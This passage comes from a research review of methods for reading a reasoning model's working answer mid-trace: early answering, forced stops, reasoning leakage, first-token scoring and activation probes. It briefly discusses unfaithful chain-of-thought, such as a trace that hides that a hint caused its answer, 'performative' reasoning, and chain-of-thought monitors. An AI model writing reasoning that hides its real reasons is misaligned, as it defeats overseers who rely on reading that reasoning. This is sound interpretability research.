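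Reasoning after that point can also change the model's final answer, even when it isn't needed to reach the right one. When asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model first came up with Moira Kelly, which is correct, then rejected that answer and moved on to Julie Kavner. Stopping after ten matching answers raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 35.0% to 38.4%.

### Why an answer can change

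A cut can change the answer because the model did not yet believe its final answer, or because the cut removed computation the model needed to reach it. Suppose the coat trace stops after "The 10% applies to $60". Nearly every continuation from there ends in $66, so in one sense the answer is fixed, but the model still has to do the addition. A wrong forced answer at this point may mean only that the model could not finish the sum in the space it had.

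The best recent measurements come from Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, who cut traces at fixed numbers of tokens and kept finished traces in the average with their own answers. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B went up steadily with the length of the trace:

| Cut point | Accuracy |
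|---|---|
| No reasoning | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Full trace | 76.8% |

This design meets the conditions for the constant-average test. If forced answers measured the model's eventual answer, their average would stay constant, but it changes. At 512 tokens, the forced and natural answer distributions must differ by about 17 percentage points on average in the probability they give to the right option. The cut has removed work that the model would have gone on to do.

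The contents of the trace matter as well as its length. When Carlon and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B's trace with one of the same length from a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, and the same change lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 18.1 points. Shuffled or random tokens lowered accuracy less than the trace from another question did. Lanham and colleagues had earlier replaced whole traces with strings of dots, which give a model extra computation but no information, and found no gain in accuracy. The rising curve therefore reflects progress on the particular question, but Carlon and colleagues write that their measurements show "which answer is available, not when the model decided".

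They also compared forced answers with answers the model had given by itself, and the two agreed at least 98.3% of the time. That is reassuring, but the check uses completed traces, which normally already contain the answer. It can't show whether forcing is valid partway through a trace, which is the case in doubt.

GPT-OSS has a setting for reasoning effort, and low effort produces shorter traces. In their main experiment, the researchers cut each high-effort trace to the same number of tokens as a completed low- or medium-effort trace on the same question, then forced an answer from both. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. One possible interpretation is that the model settles on an answer sooner at low effort.

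Most of the difference arose because one trace had finished and the other hadn't. At a cut of 512 tokens, lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to that gap. Pairs in which both were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within those pairs was clearly different from zero. A forced answer from an unfinished high-effort trace therefore shows how the model answers when a longer line of reasoning is interrupted, and is weak evidence of what high effort leads the model to think.

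An instruction can also change the unfinished reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer, accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of this gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0) among pairs in which both runs were unfinished. By 2,048 tokens, the overall advantage had shrunk to one point and was no longer clear. Two forced answers at the same cut can therefore differ because the model organised its work differently, even if it would eventually have given the same answer.

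Some wrong forced answers predict the final answer. Carlon and colleagues let Qwen continue from points where its forced answer was wrong. Depending on the test, 35.8% to 55.8% of the continuations ended on the same wrong answer, and 26.5% to 38.2% ended on the right one. When they instead asked the model for an immediate answer from the same points, 20.0% to 30.1% of the answers were right. Much of the apparent correction therefore needed no further reasoning, which suggests that the original forced answers depended partly on how the researchers obtained them.

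### Whether part of a trace can be worse than none

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found that models can do worse with truncated reasoning than with none. They measured how many tokens four models normally used on maths problems, then capped the models at between 10% and 70% of that number. With the cap at 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of problems with ordinary reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. With the cap at 10%, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with reasoning and 67% without. The researchers conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads models. If a forced answer reported a belief that improves as the model reasons, partial reasoning should usually have been better than none.

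This experiment capped the model's output, whereas early answering saves a partial trace and asks for an answer from it. Su and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model produced the correct final answer, so a model that ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning would presumably have failed without answering. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored 0% with reasoning at the 10% cap. A misled model should still solve an occasional problem, especially if it can solve half of them without reasoning, so missing answers are the more likely cause.

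The same explanation fits two other results from Su and colleagues. At the 30% cap, Gemini scored 43% when it had to reason in code and 0% in written comments. In the code condition, the researchers ran the program to get the answer, so the model didn't need any tokens to state it. With ordinary reasoning, Grok 4.1 still solved 83% of problems at the 10% cap. It may reason more robustly than the others, as Su and colleagues think, or it may just leave enough tokens to state an answer.

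The collapse in *Broken Chains* is weak evidence that a model's own partial reasoning is worse than none. When Carlon and colleagues did force an answer, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy was higher after 512 tokens of reasoning than after none, and it rose again at each later cut. Some of the smaller models they tested had slight reversals at late cuts, and averages can hide individual questions on which partial reasoning does harm. Even a complete trace can hurt, as Lanham and colleagues' five-point drop on HellaSwag shows.

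### One cut scored in different ways

Early-answering results also depend on what researchers count as a change. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether models rely more on their reasoning in languages they saw less of in training. For example, a model that can't recall a fact in Yoruba might have to follow written reasoning that it could ignore in English. The researchers tested four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same 1,347 questions in eight languages.

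For the early-answering part, they kept only the first third of each trace. They then measured how far the probability and log probability of the model's original answer fell, and whether another answer had become more probable.

These scores can treat the same pair of results very differently. Suppose the answers to two questions each have a probability of 0.99 after the full trace, and cutting the trace lowers one to 0.10 and the other to 0.001. Both answers flip, and the falls in probability are nearly equal, at 0.89 and 0.989. The falls in log-probability are 2.3 and 6.9, so by that score the second question counts three times as much as the first.

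On questions that mainly test knowledge, the direction of the result depended on the measure used. For every tenfold increase in the text available in a language, the fall in log-probability shrank by 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts, but the fall in probability grew by 0.015 and the rate of flipped answers rose by 0.013. None of these slopes was statistically significant. When the researchers kept only correct answers, a precaution prompted by Bentham and colleagues' criticism, the log-probability slope changed direction and no longer fit the hypothesis.

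Resck and colleagues still found better support for their hypothesis when they replaced or altered the text of the trace, but early answering was the weakest of their tests on this point. On reasoning questions, cutting the trace mattered more in languages with more text, the opposite of what they had predicted, and this result was significant under all three scores. After they dropped the two models that had produced few valid answers in the rarer languages, it was significant only when scored by the fall in probability. A claim about how much a model relies on its trace should hold under more than one way of scoring, but much of the earlier work reports only whether the answer changed.

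### Unneeded reasoning and misleading reasoning

Suppose a model's forced answer matches its final answer, the trace doesn't state that answer before the cut, and shuffling the options has ruled out a preference for one letter. An experimenter can then reasonably conclude that the model could produce the answer without the later reasoning. More evidence would be needed to conclude that the later reasoning played no part when the model ran uninterrupted.

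The model might have had two ways to get $66 for the coat: doing the arithmetic internally or using the written sum. With the written sum deleted, it could still do the arithmetic internally and give the same answer, even if it would normally have used the written sum. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show which method the model normally uses.

Saying that the trace is misleading goes further still. A maths teacher who sees at once that the coat costs $66 can still write out correct working for a pupil, and the working accurately explains why the answer is $66. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but worry that nothing guarantees it. If the answer would be the same whatever the trace contained, a correct answer gives the reader no reason to trust the trace. That is a good reason for caution in safety work, where people hope to catch bad intentions by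 reading a model's reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning is false.

A trace can also mislead when the answer depends on it completely. Suppose the coat question comes with a note that a professor favours C. The model might write a plausible argument that the 10% applies to the original $80, never mention the professor, and answer C ($68). Early answering could give this trace a high score, because the forced answer might change to C only after the model had written the argument. The trace would still leave out the real reason for the answer, which is the professor's note. For this reason, Resck and colleagues call dependence on the trace only "one facet of faithfulness".

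Changing the question is a more direct way to look for misleading reasoning. In the honest coat trace, the answer is $66 because the 10% rise applies to the sale price. If the experimenter rewrites the question so that the rise is 10% of the original price, a model that works as its trace describes should switch to $68. If the trace includes all the model's reasons, removing the professor's note should not change the answer. Either test can expose a false explanation even when the model already had its answer before it started writing.

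## Experiments on what models do after a forced stop

Early-answering scores compare two answers and leave out whatever the model writes between the stop and the forced answer. A forced stop can measure the model's state at the cut only if the model then answers without further reasoning. If it first writes another 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer shows what it had concluded by the end of that reasoning.

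### Reasoning that moves into the reply

Wu and colleagues measured both the length and the accuracy of the reply after a stop. They used two hard stops. The looser one only closes the thinking block, and the stricter one also opens an answer box for maths or a code block for programming.

Accuracy mostly rose as the cut moved later. For the three main models on AIME, a hard stop lowered accuracy mainly on problems whose uninterrupted traces were of medium length. It made almost no difference on problems with the shortest traces and did little harm on those with the longest, which the models usually got wrong even without a stop.

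On AIME and the programming problems, stopping early also made the replies longer, sometimes ten times as long as after a full trace. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage, because the model continues in its reply the reasoning it would have done in the thinking block. Asking for terse reasoning from the start didn't prevent it. With such a prompt, Qwen3-8B's replies after a cut at 30% were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on the programming problems.

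On maths problems, the stricter stop shortened the replies and lowered accuracy. The traces were the same up to the cut, so the model probably worked out at least some of its right answers after the looser stop in the reply itself. An early-answering test that closes the reasoning block and accepts any answer that eventually follows would count those answers as ones the model already had at the cut.

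The stricter stop had little effect on programming, because the model could keep reasoning in code comments. In one example, it had to find which roads in a network were essential to the shortest route. Its reply had the required format, but after writing a short program it filled the comments with attempts to work out the rule and remarks such as "I'm stuck" and "Let me think again".

It is harder for a model to reason inside an answer box, but it can keep writing after the box. Wu and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B how old Caroline is if she is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4. They stopped the model while it was still working out what "times older" means. It put 12 in the box, then wrote a step-by-step explanation that ended with a second box containing 24, the expected answer. Neither number had appeared in the trace before the stop. A scorer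 would record the model's belief as 12 or 24 depending on whether it reads the first box or the last.

The smallest models often explained their answers after giving them, which made their replies long even under the strict stop. Text written after the first answer can't have influenced it, so a long reply is evidence of leakage only when the working comes before the answer.

### Models that end their reasoning twice

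Some models keep reasoning after a forced stop and then write the end-of-thinking marker again. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, using four open-weight models: two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. They used five benchmarks, four in maths and one in graduate-level science.

Koh and colleagues chose where to stop the model with two methods designed to save computation. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and stops if the model gives that answer with more than 95% confidence. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and stops after three matching answers in a row. After either kind of stop, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker and let the model write its reply. Most of the stops therefore came at points where a forced answer already looked settled.

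Averaged over the five benchmarks, the marker reappeared in between 1.3% of replies (Qwen3-14B) and 33.9% (QwQ-32B), both with DEER. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average was 16.3% with DEER and 28.4% with DynaSoR, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. These averages include traces that the models ended themselves, after which the marker never reappeared. Among the traces that DEER cut short, QwQ-32B's average was 45.6%.

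Regeneration was also more common when the stop removed more of the reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 with DEER, regeneration was rare when the stop removed less than 20% of the trace, but happened about 40% of the time when it removed 90% to 100%.

Koh and colleagues split 168 of this model's replies at the second marker. The model seems to have finished its reasoning in the first part and written its normal reply in the second. The length of the first part had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens that the early stop had saved, and the length of the second had a correlation of 0.71 with the length of the model's uninterrupted reply. Harder problems tend to make everything longer, which could account for some of this, but the content of the two parts also fits the explanation. On AIME, the first part typically contained 4,674 tokens and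 22 uses of "Wait", while the second contained 463 tokens and none.

A model can resume reasoning without writing a second marker. Koh and colleagues looked for replies that contained "Wait" but ended normally without a second marker, and found them for at most 4.3% of questions in any combination of model and stopping method. Counting second markers therefore probably finds most of the resumed reasoning in these models, though "Wait" is only a crude sign that reasoning has resumed.

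### Making the model attend to the stop

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models weren't paying enough attention to the inserted marker. In a language model, attention determines how much each new token draws on each earlier one. The network gives every earlier token a score s and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers added a constant α to the marker's score while the model wrote its reply:

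marker's share = e^(s + α) ÷ (e^(s + α) + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

Setting α to 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to every other token by e⁴, or about 55, so a marker that would have received 0.1% of the attention gets about 5%. Everything before the marker stays the same, so any change in the reply must come from how the model treats the stop.

This cut the average regeneration rate of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DEER from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of its replies. Applying the same bias to the token just before the marker had the opposite effect. Applying it to the marker that opens the thinking block, or to a token ten places before the stop, produced no clear reduction.

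Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%, but this hides a loss in the replies that had originally resumed reasoning:

| Benchmark | Replies that had resumed reasoning | Accuracy without the bias | Accuracy with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% | 68.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 18 | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
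| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Across all 178 of these replies, correct answers fell from 155 to 135. Koh and colleagues think the resumed reasoning had been making up for the part that the early stop removed. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks for the replies that had not resumed reasoning, so damage to the model from the bias seems unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

This is some of the best evidence that an answer after a forced stop can depend on new reasoning. The trace up to the stop was the same in both conditions, but at least 20 correct answers disappeared when the model attended more to the instruction to stop.

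Attention explains only part of this, though. When Koh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B an empty thinking block with no reasoning, it wrote a second marker 60.3% of the time. With DEER, a smaller bias (α = 2) lowered the model's rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. The researchers suspect that QwQ-32B learned in training to write the marker at that point.

### Starting from an empty thinking block

Stopping a model before it has written any reasoning might show what it already knows. The best-known method of this kind is NoThinking, which Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used to save computation in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They prefilled the thinking block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and closed it. A simpler version in *AdaptThink* (2025) leaves the block empty, which at least avoids telling the model something false about what it has done.

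In Ma and colleagues' tests, the model still wrote a step-by-step solution in its reply. It used between a half and a fifth of the usual tokens, and did as well as with full reasoning on two sets of theorem-proving problems. This shows that the model could manage without a long search through possible approaches, but not that it knew the answer before it began to write.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two modes at equal length, forcing an answer from any ordinary reasoning trace that was unfinished at the token limit. With about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, a set of competition maths problems, NoThinking scored 51.3 and ordinary reasoning scored 28.9. Forced answers after 700 tokens of ordinary reasoning therefore greatly understated what the model could do with that many tokens.

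Some models start reasoning even after an empty thinking block. According to a survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues observed that models either answered directly, reasoned and then produced a second end-of-thinking marker, or reasoned without producing one. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that models resumed reasoning more often on harder problems, in 42.6% of replies on AIME 2024 compared with 9.4% on MATH-500.

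Zhang and colleagues gave the model 256 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, and it solved 73.3% of the problems at least once. When they excluded attempts in which it had resumed reasoning, the figure fell to 46.7%. Part of that fall is automatic, because removing attempts leaves fewer chances to succeed and the hardest problems probably lost the most attempts, but a score labelled "no thinking" can still include a substantial amount of reasoning.

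### Models that panic when told to hurry

Asking a model to answer faster leaves its thinking block open. On easy problems, the models Wu and colleagues tested usually shortened their reasoning and kept their accuracy. On AIME and the programming problems, some models stopped almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as closing the thinking block within 1% of the remaining context (the text the model could still have written). They checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with this rule in 90% of them.

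GPT-OSS-20B's panic rate was highest when the request came early. On AIME, it was 27.2% of runs at the 10% point, 30.5% at the 30% point and 4.6% at the 90% point. The panic rate was higher for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, at 52.8% compared with 30.7% for the smaller model. Accuracy dropped by up to 30%, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to panic.

One of their examples shows that a rushed answer can mislead. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to write the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won something, as a fraction m/n and then give m + n. GPT-OSS had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, and was checking this when the request arrived. The probability is 1/115, so the answer is 116. In its rushed reply, the model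 repeated the correct count of 115 but wrote the final fraction as 1/105 and answered 106.

Anyone who took 106 as the model's working answer would be wrong about what it had worked out. The wording of the request may have contributed to the rush. The researchers had written it into the trace in the model's own voice, ending with a promise to "deliver the solution without delay", and the model then wrote that it had everything it needed. A request like this leaves plenty of room for new computation but can also make the model skip computation it would otherwise have done, so the result is a poor guide to both its working answer and the answer it would have reached without the interruption.

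### The first token and the written answer

Researchers can avoid long replies by reading only the probabilities of the first answer token, a common practice for multiple-choice tests even before reasoning models existed. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the most probable letter matched the answer the model went on to write. On opinion-survey questions, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B chat and 13.3% of the time for Llama 2 70B chat.

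Refusals caused many of these mismatches, since a model that is about to decline still gives some probability to every letter. But written and first-token answers also disagreed on factual questions. On MMLU, the smaller Llama 2 model's written answers were right 41.0% of the time and its first-token answers 34.9%, and the mismatch rate was 51.4%.

Prompt wording could also change the first token much more than the written answer. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) later found that written answers generally changed less when the prompt varied.

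An answer stem fixes part of this problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways the first token can mislead. The model may start with something other than an option letter, such as "I believe", or with a letter that isn't its answer, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". They began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measured the next token.

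Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose for all eight models, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, and an instruction in the prompt alone raised the score to 70.2%. A model can therefore get a low first-token score just because it was about to start its reply in a different way.

Many tests end the prompt with "Answer:" but differ in whether they treat the following space as a separate token or as part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) found that this choice changed accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points, for a 72-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag. The changes on MMLU were smaller, but enough to alter which model came first. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and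 was no longer statistically significant. This suggests the choice is less of a concern for answers forced from finished traces than for those forced from traces that haven't reached an answer.

### Probabilities that leave out what the model was about to write

First-token scoring usually counts only the permitted answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. In the coat example, suppose the model has a 99% chance of starting its reply with "The", a 0.9% chance of starting with B and a 0.1% chance of starting with C. After rescaling, B gets 90%. A model that was certain to write a letter and favoured B nine to one would get the same score.

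In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question that included an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, the model's most probable first token was a letter, because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a million billion, but the scoring method still turned those probabilities into a forecast.

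Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance. The probability that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong was 0.493. When Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", this figure rose to 0.615. With this opening, the models put most of their probability on the permitted numbers, but the forecasts were still slightly less accurate overall than always answering 50%.

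A score can be useful even when the combined probability of the answer options is low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the models had to say whether a proposed answer to a trivia question was true. "True" and "False" together typically had less than a one-in-ten-million chance of coming next, yet their relative probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. The probabilities contained some information about the answer even though the models were unlikely to express it in those words. This is a point in favour of forced answers, but finding out which scores contained the information required comparing them with the correct answers.

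### How little room a demand can leave

Koh and colleagues tried several ways of ending the same traces from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which DEER had selected. These are averages over the five benchmarks:

| How the researchers ended the reasoning | Replies with a second marker | Tokens in the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking marker alone | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
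| Marker, with the model unable to write it again | 0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |
| Two markers | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
| A sentence announcing the final answer, then the marker | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| Marker, then the opening of an answer box | 1.6% | 136 | 74.2% |

Preventing the model from writing the marker again made the replies longer, so the second marker was a symptom of continued reasoning rather than its cause. The sentence "Based on the reasoning up until now, I will now present my final answer" was much better at stopping the reasoning. An answer box was the most effective, with replies averaging 3 tokens on the science questions and 12 on GSM8K. Some replies on AIME were still long, which raised the average there to 603 tokens.

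The box did not reduce average accuracy here, whereas Wu and colleagues found that a strict format did. This is probably because a strict format does little harm to accuracy once the model has an answer, but more while it is still working one out. DEER had mostly stopped the model at points where it could already fill in a box with high confidence, while Wu and colleagues cut the trace at fixed fractions, whether or not an answer was ready.

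Reading the probabilities of a single letter after an answer stem is stricter still, because the model writes no working. The network can still compute something new while it processes the stem, but it can't write down an intermediate result and build on it. For an open maths answer, the nearest equivalent is an answer box, with the researcher recording only the first complete answer. Closing the thinking block or using a code block that permits comments leaves the model much more room to write out working.

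Besides lowering accuracy, the strict methods can hide that a model hadn't finished reasoning. If the model has only worked out the sale price when it has to continue from "The best answer is (", it can't write that it still has to add the 10%. The looser stop would show that the model hadn't finished, but its eventual answer would also reflect the work it did after the cut.

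## Forced answers compared with probes of internal activations

An activation probe can be used without forcing the model to answer, so forcing can't have produced what the probe detects. If the probe doesn't detect the model's final answer but the model gives that answer when forced, forcing may have prompted a new calculation, or the probe may have missed an answer that was already there.

### Three ways to predict the final answer

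*Reasoning Theater* compares probes with forced answers on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers, mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire, collected reasoning traces on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU. At points throughout each trace, they used three methods to predict the letter the model would give as its final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

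A simple probe using one token's activations was right only 31.85% of the time on MMLU, compared with 25% for guessing. Attention probes did much better. They learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine the tokens' activations. The researchers trained one for each layer, on traces cut at random points. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace.

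The forced-answer method made the model fill in an answer field and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. The third method used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor that read the trace so far and predicted which option it was heading towards. The monitor was told not to solve the question itself, and to return "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final letter well from the start of the trace, while the monitor needed much more of the trace. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved together. *Reasoning Theater* describes the MMLU pattern as performative reasoning, meaning the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through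 all four options three times, while the probe gave one option over 90% throughout.

### The gap in slopes

To measure performative reasoning, the researchers compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, measured its slope at every 5% of the trace, and averaged the difference between the monitor's slope and that of the probe or forced answer. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 85% to 95% over the trace and the monitor's rises in a straight line from 35% to 90%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and the difference is 0.45.

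| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A high value usually means that the monitor started far behind and caught up. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a clear split between performative reasoning on easy questions and genuine reasoning on hard ones. The split is less clear for GPT-OSS-120B, whose GPQA values are about half its MMLU values. The measure doesn't capture a constant gap, so a monitor that stayed 40 points behind the probe would score zero. DeepSeek-R1's low GPQA values are therefore informative only because the three accuracy curves also start close together.

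The monitor's instructions explain part of the gap on MMLU. Someone who knows the subject can often predict a model's answer to an easy question without reading its reasoning, but the monitor wasn't allowed to do this. A large gap therefore means that the model could already produce an answer its trace had not yet stated. It doesn't mean that the model was concealing anything. In their summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers say that "performative" is not an accusation of deception.

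### The case for calling it a belief

The researchers treat the early agreement between probe and forced answer as evidence of what the model believes. The two methods have different weaknesses. Forcing an answer inserts text that could prompt the model to answer, which the probe doesn't do. The probe relies on a classifier that someone else trained, which a forced answer doesn't need because the model produces it directly. Both methods also scored poorly at the start of GPQA traces, so they don't find an early answer in every case.

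The probe's confidence also predicted its accuracy well. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and taking the probe's prediction as the answer, cut token use on MMLU by 67.7% while keeping 96.7% of the original accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 also wrote things like "Wait" less often when the probe found a settled answer, which fits this interpretation. In 215 of its 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

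The timing of probe shifts and reconsiderations within a trace was less consistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. On GPQA this pattern disappeared, and changing the window length or the threshold for a large shift altered the results substantially. If the probe tracks a belief that the model revises as it writes, reconsiderations should follow large shifts more consistently.

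### A probe trained on final answers makes a forecast

The researchers trained the probe on each trace's final answer, so it learns to predict that answer. Training penalises the probe for giving the actual final answer a low probability, and the penalty is smallest when the probe gives each answer its true probability of being final. A perfect probe would therefore output the natural answer distribution, Nₖ.

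In the earlier coat example, 60% of continuations end in B, but the forced answer gives C 90%. A perfect probe would give B 60%. The two would disagree even if both worked correctly, because the probe would be estimating the model's final answer, while the forced answer might reflect its working answer.

*Reasoning Theater* scores each method by how often it matches the model's own final answer. By this measure even a perfect forecast improves as the trace gets longer, unlike the average chance of a correct answer, which stays constant. After three sentences of the coat trace, the best prediction is B, which is right 60% of the time. After the fourth sentence, the model has either applied the 10% to $60 and will end in B 98% of the time, or applied it to $80 and will end in C 97% of the time. The best prediction is now right 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 97% = 97.6% of the time. In general, the accuracy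 of the best prediction can't fall on average as more of the trace becomes available:

E[maxₐ Nₖ₊₁(a)] ≥ E[maxₐ Nₖ(a)]

Any method that tracks the model's final answer should therefore produce a rising curve, so a falling curve would suggest that the method is tracking something else.

### Why the two disagree in smaller models

*Reasoning Theater* also covers four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, probe accuracy rose through the trace in all four, but forced-answer accuracy did not keep up. For the two smallest models, the probe was more accurate throughout. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the two methods were about equally accurate in the first half of the trace, and then the forced answers became less accurate.

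This fall is hard to explain if forced answers measure which answer the model will end up giving. Forced answers must have been measuring something else in the second half of the trace, or demanding an answer must have interfered with the model. The researchers cut the trace at percentages of its length, so the rule above holds only approximately.

The researchers favour interference as the explanation. Ending the reasoning abruptly is off-policy, and they suggest that small models cope with it less well. Forced answers did better relative to the probe in larger models, which fits this suggestion. The *VERS* results showed that the form of the demand can also make a large difference. However, Carlon and colleagues' forced answers nearly always matched the model's own on completed traces, so forcing doesn't always interfere late in a trace.

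For the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers also suggest that the forced answer depends too heavily on whatever the model is currently working through. If the trace has just begun to consider option C, the model may answer C because it is the latest option discussed, even though the model was about to reject it. The forced answer would then be a poor measure of both the answer the model currently favors and the one it will eventually reach.

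The probe may also do better because it combines traces of an answer that are present in the activations but that the model itself does not use. Testing this requires altering those traces and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, which *Reasoning Theater* does not do.

The comparison also favours the probe because the researchers trained it on the same kind of label they later used to score it. It could learn patterns that help predict the model's final answer, such as how often the model switches from the first option it favours. The forced answer had no such training. The researchers also reported the best probe from dozens of layers, which gives it a further small advantage. Even if forcing an answer didn't disrupt the model at all, the trained probe could still be better at predicting the final answer.

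These explanations could all be true. Testing gentler demands for an answer would show how much of the gap comes from interference, but comparing both methods with resampled continuations would be more informative, because resampling directly measures how often the model naturally reaches each answer.

The forced answer was also sometimes better in the large models. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, it was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did better than the forced answer on MMLU but worse on GPQA. The researchers had trained the probes on MMLU, and GPT-OSS-120B's probe was right only 50.74% of the time on GPQA, so it may have done worse there because it transferred poorly to the new questions.

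### Probes that find the next word instead

A trace often mentions an answer and then rejects it. The coat trace might include "Could it be $68? No, because the 10% applies to $60." Just before the model writes "$68", its activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe could find $68 there even if the model never favoured that answer.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this with a method they call emission-controlled probing. At the same token, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another, of the same design, to predict its final answer. They used synthetic puzzles with several candidates in matching roles, so that nothing superficial gave away the answer. In the main analysis, they included only traces that ended correctly, and probed just before the model first named a wrong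 candidate, if it had not yet named the right one.

| Model | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Chance is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always wrong, which leaves one fewer possibility. After subtracting chance, the gap between the two targets was 69.6 percentage points for Qwen and 57.5 for Llama. The probes could identify the candidate the model was about to name, but gave almost no information about its final answer.

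The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, no better than chance. One token before, it was right 85.7% of the time. A researcher who checked only that last position could easily mistake the model's preparation to write the next word for a settled decision.

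Han and colleagues tested the probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to Qwen's activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe would have detected a natural signal of similar size and form. It might still have missed a signal that the model encoded differently.

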